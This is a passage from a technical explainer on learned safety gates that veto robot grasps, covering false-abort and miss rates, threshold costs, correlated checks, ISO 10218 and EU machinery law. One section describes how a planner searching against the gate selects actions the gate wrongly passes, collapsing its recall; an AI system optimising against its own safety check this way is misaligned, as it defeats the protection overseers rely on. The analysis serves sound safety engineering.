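| 50% | 440 | 40 | 60 | 92% |
| 2% | 18 | 78 | 2 | 18% |

At a 2% failure rate, more than four out of five alarms stop a good grasp, although the gate is as accurate as before. The gate is still useful because it lowers the failure rate among the grasps it permits from 2% to about 0.27%.

The confidence intervals make the second row much less certain than it looks. With a false-abort rate from 2% to 25%, the gate could stop between 22 and 245 good grasps per 1,000. With a miss rate from 4% to 30%, it could let through between one and six bad ones. The false-abort rate is easier to measure more precisely than the miss rate because good grasps are plentiful. A gate that stops none of 149 good grasps has a false-abort rate below 2% at 95% confidence.

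Recall may also change as the policy improves. A policy that misses half its cups probably makes some large errors, which are easy to detect. If an improved policy fails in only 2% of attempts, it may miss mostly by a few millimetres, and the 88% recall measured in the trial might not hold for those failures.

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. If a gate with the cup gate's rates checked every movement, it would prevent 88 of those mistakes and miss 12, but it would also stop 792 good movements.

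### Choosing which error to make

Raising the threshold reduces false aborts but lets more failures through. Where to set it depends on how bad a miss is. If a false abort costs 1 unit and a miss costs M units, the average cost per attempt is

f · (1 − r) · M + (1 − f) · a

The table shows this for a hypothetical gate whose scores for good and bad grasps follow two bell curves of equal width. Its AUROC is 0.96, the same as the cup gate's. The failure rate is 2%, and all figures are per 1,000 attempts.

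| Threshold | False aborts | Misses | Cost if M = 10 | Cost if M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 245 | 0.7 | 252 | 317 |
| Medium | 78 | 2.8 | 107 | 363 |
| High | 20 | 6.7 | 87 | 692 |
| No gate | 0 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |

For a plastic cup that the robot can pick up again, M might be 10 or less. The high threshold is then the best of the four choices, and the low threshold is worse than having no gate. For a glass of hot tea beside somebody's hand, M could be far above 100, and the low threshold becomes the better choice even though it stops a quarter of all good grasps.

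Zheng and colleagues chose thresholds that maximise recall minus the false-abort rate. When half of the grasps fail, these thresholds are best if a miss is as bad as a false abort. At a 2% failure rate, they are best only if a miss is 49 times as bad, because there are 49 good grasps for every bad one. A threshold that suited the trial may therefore be wrong for the same robot with the same gate a year later, if the failure rate has changed.

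The scores need the same adjustment. ContactGuard trains its classifier with weights that make failures and successes count equally, so its output is closest to a failure probability for a robot that fails half the time. If the classifier is well calibrated in that setting, a cup score of 0.487, right at the threshold, means a failure probability of about 1.9% on a robot that fails in 2% of attempts. Displaying that score as "49% risk" would badly mislead an operator.

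The pencil results give an example with measured rates. Using three cameras instead of one raised the failures caught from 15 to 19 of 22, but it also raised the good grasps stopped from 1 to 3 of 28. At a 2% failure rate, the three-camera gate looks less clearly better, because it would stop 105 good grasps per 1,000 instead of 35, and miss 2.7 bad ones instead of 6.4. It is the cheaper choice only if a miss costs more than about 19 false aborts. (That figure rests on one false abort and three, so the true break-even point could be quite different.)

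### When two checks miss the same grasp

A second check reduces misses only if it catches failures that the first check misses. If each check misses 12% of failures and their errors are independent, both miss 0.12 × 0.12, or 1.4%. If they always miss the same failed grasps, the combined miss rate stays at 12%. The table shows the effect per 1,000 attempts at a 2% failure rate, with an 8% false-abort rate for each check.

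| Rule | Misses | False aborts |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 2.4 | 78 |
| Stop if either raises an alarm, independent errors | 0.3 | 151 |
| Stop if either raises an alarm, identical errors | 2.4 | 78 |
| Stop only if both raise an alarm, independent errors | 4.5 | 6 |

Even in the best case, aborting when either alarm fires reduces misses but nearly doubles false aborts. If the robot aborts only when both alarms fire, false aborts almost disappear, but misses nearly double.

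A single shared weakness can remove most of the benefit of a second check. Suppose the rim of the cup is hidden from the camera in 10% of failed grasps, and both checks miss all of these. Each check also misses 2.2% of the remaining failures, independently of the other. Each then misses 12% of failures overall, and the two together miss 10%, rather than the 1.4% expected if all their errors were independent. A third check that used the same camera would leave the figure at 10%.

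A shared gap in the training data, such as a lack of grasps that fail because the cup is wet, can have the same effect as a shared camera. A shared latent is also a risk. A failure classifier like ContactGuard's works quite differently from a measure of disagreement between networks like UNISafe's, but if both receive the same latent, neither can use a detail the encoder discarded.

ContactGuard's published counts show how hard it is to tell from separate results whether two checks miss the same failures. Of 25 failed towel grasps, the full gate missed 6, and the version that classifies the scene and the actions without a rollout missed 12. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to share about three misses. The totals allow anywhere from zero to six, and Zheng and colleagues don't report the overlap. Independence would be a poor assumption, since both versions use the same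 cameras and the same frozen encoder.

To measure joint misses, engineers have to run both checks on the same real failed grasps and count how many both checks miss. Supporting the 1.4% figure at 95% confidence takes 207 failures with no joint miss. Multiplying the two miss rates is not a substitute for this test, because it assumes that the checks miss failures independently.

Some pairs of checks are less likely to fail together. A second camera across the table can see a rim that the first one can't. Comparing the commanded gripper path with the predicted one uses joint angles, so bad lighting affects only one side of the comparison. A simulator running the commanded action may still share an error with another check if it reconstructs the scene from the same camera.

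### When a planner searches against the gate

ContactGuard's recall applies to a policy that proposes one action chunk without using the gate's output. For future work, Zheng and colleagues suggest selecting a new chunk after an abort or combining the gate with a policy that offers several candidates. Either change would make the measured recall unreliable, because the planner would favor chunks that the gate wrongly accepts, as well as chunks whose outcomes the world model mispredicts.

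Suppose a gate catches 99% of randomly chosen bad grasps. If none of a planner's 800 candidates would work, the gate will still pass about eight of them, and a planner that looks for the lowest failure score will almost certainly pick one of the eight. The gate's recall on the grasps the planner picks in such scenes is therefore close to zero, although the 99% was correct for the grasps the engineers tested.

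If the planner ranks candidates with the same world model that the gate uses, a falsely predicted lift both improves a bad grasp's rank and lowers its predicted risk. This happens even if the planner has no access to the gate's score.

Engineers can reduce the problem by keeping the gate's score out of the planner's search and using a different model for the check. Before deployment, they can also have the planner search for grasps that pass the gate, then carry out those grasps on something unbreakable. Recall will probably be much lower on those grasps than on ordinary ones, but it is the relevant figure for a robot that plans by searching.

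### What industrial safety rules require

Factories already have rules for how reliable a protective function must be. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, and its 2025 edition assigns a default reliability to each function. A designer can depart from the default after a more thorough risk assessment, as IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains. The levels come from another standard, ISO 13849-1, and run from a, the lowest, to e. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists the range of dangerous failures per hour for each. Combining the two gives these limits:

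| Safety function | Result | Default level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous functions stop | c | Fewer than 3 |
| Protective stop | Functions guarded by a protective device stop | d | Fewer than 1 |
| Reduced speed | Speed stays at or below 250 mm/s | d | Fewer than 1 |

A million hours is 114 years of continuous running.

By comparison, a robot that attempts one grasp a minute and would fail in 2% of them would make 1.2 bad grasps an hour without the cup gate. The gate misses 12% of those, or about one every seven hours. Level a, the lowest level, allows at most one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, so the gate's misses are about 1,400 times too frequent to meet it.

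The comparison is rough because the two rates count different things. A dangerous failure in the standard is a loss of the protective function, such as a stop circuit that no longer stops the robot. A gate that misses a bad grasp is still working as designed, and the miss usually endangers nobody. But suppose one miss in a hundred could injure someone. To keep such misses below one per million hours, the gate could miss no more than about 1 in 12,000 bad grasps. Showing this would take some 36,000 bad grasps without a miss, and the largest of ContactGuard's live trials had 25.

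These figures support using such a gate as an extra veto where stopping is safe. If it catches 70% of bad grasps instead of 88%, it is still better than having no gate, as long as the false aborts are tolerable. The figures don't support letting the robot move faster or people stand closer when an action passes the gate, because every miss would then remove a protection that people were relying on.

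The standards also address joint failure. According to an article in ELE Times, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required redundancy for safety functions by default, and the new edition drops this requirement. According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), which describes the draft, a low enough rate of dangerous failures could replace a redundant design. For ISO 13849-1, Pilz's *EN ISO 13849-1* lists common-cause failures among the things designers must assess for each subsystem, so a design doesn't earn credit just for having two channels.

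Part 1 of ISO 10218 excludes service, healthcare and consumer robots (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025), so it doesn't cover some of the robots in these examples, such as a household robot that fetches cups.

### Machine learning in European machinery law

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the Machinery Directive. It covers safety components, including software, whose failure would endanger people. Its high-risk categories include safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* confirms that an outside body must assess whether these components meet the rules.

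Whether a grasp gate falls into this category depends mainly on its purpose. It is probably a safety component if the manufacturer relies on it to stop a robot from dropping a heavy part on a worker, but probably not if it only saves time by avoiding failed grasps. The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving", so it is debatable whether the category covers a network like ContactGuard's, whose weights stay fixed after training.

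The regulation also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change these limits in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space. Its manufacturer must also enable the recording of data about safety-related software decisions and keep each record for a year. An execution gate that logs the reason for every refusal would collect some of this data.

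Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, reports in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the change didn't move the 2027 date.

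In the period in between, a manufacturer will have to show that a learned safety component doesn't create a hazard, but it won't yet have detailed machinery rules about matters such as training data. Social Europe's opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that manufacturers will temporarily have no equivalent AI-specific duties for safety functions. EUROGIP points out that the Machinery Regulation's general health and safety requirements still apply in full.

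### Safeguards that don't use the prediction

Engineers keep speed limits, force limits and emergency stops separate from the world model so that one error can't cause a dangerous movement and also disable the protection against it. If the model wrongly predicts that the space beside a cup is empty, the policy may send the arm into somebody's hand. A speed limit based on joint sensor readings still applies, because it doesn't depend on that prediction. If the limit keeps the arm to 250 mm/s instead of 1 m/s, the collision has one sixteenth of the energy.

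Independence also makes the evidence easier to get. A speed monitor compares the measured speed with a fixed limit, and does so in the same way for a cup, a towel or an unfamiliar object. Engineers can estimate how often the monitor will fail from the failure rates of its parts. For a learned gate, they have to collect examples of failed grasps, and they may have to collect more for each new object.

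For robots that work without a fence, ISO 10218 limits the force and pressure of contact with a person. IBF Solutions describes separate cases for a body part that the robot clamps and one that it only pushes aside. Pressure matters most for sharp edges and force for broad surfaces. The limits are based on the assumption that unintended contact will sometimes happen, and are meant to keep it from causing injury.

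They do much less for the object. Most contact errors involve ordinary speeds and small forces.

| Contact error | Why the safeguards don't prevent it |
|---|---|
| The fingers close on air | The speed is normal and there is no contact force |
| A finger pushes the cup off the table | A 0.2 kg cup with a friction coefficient of 0.5 slides at about 1 newton |
| The grip is too weak | The force is too low, not too high |
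| The gripper lets go too early | Opening the fingers breaks no limit |
| The cup slips while the arm carries it | It falls 1 m in 0.45 seconds, and stopping the arm doesn't catch it |

An emergency stop also works only if somebody notices the danger and presses the button. Under the Machinery Regulation, it must back up other safeguards, not replace them. It must also stop the hazardous process without creating new risks, which is difficult when a robot is pouring or carrying something.

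A dropped object can be a safety problem too. The regulation requires that no piece held by a machine may fall or be thrown out. A gate that predicts slips could make drops less frequent, but it can't meet that requirement alone because its miss rate could be as high as 30%. A gripper that locks mechanically around the object, or a barrier that keeps people out from under the arm's path, protects people even if the model misses a slip.
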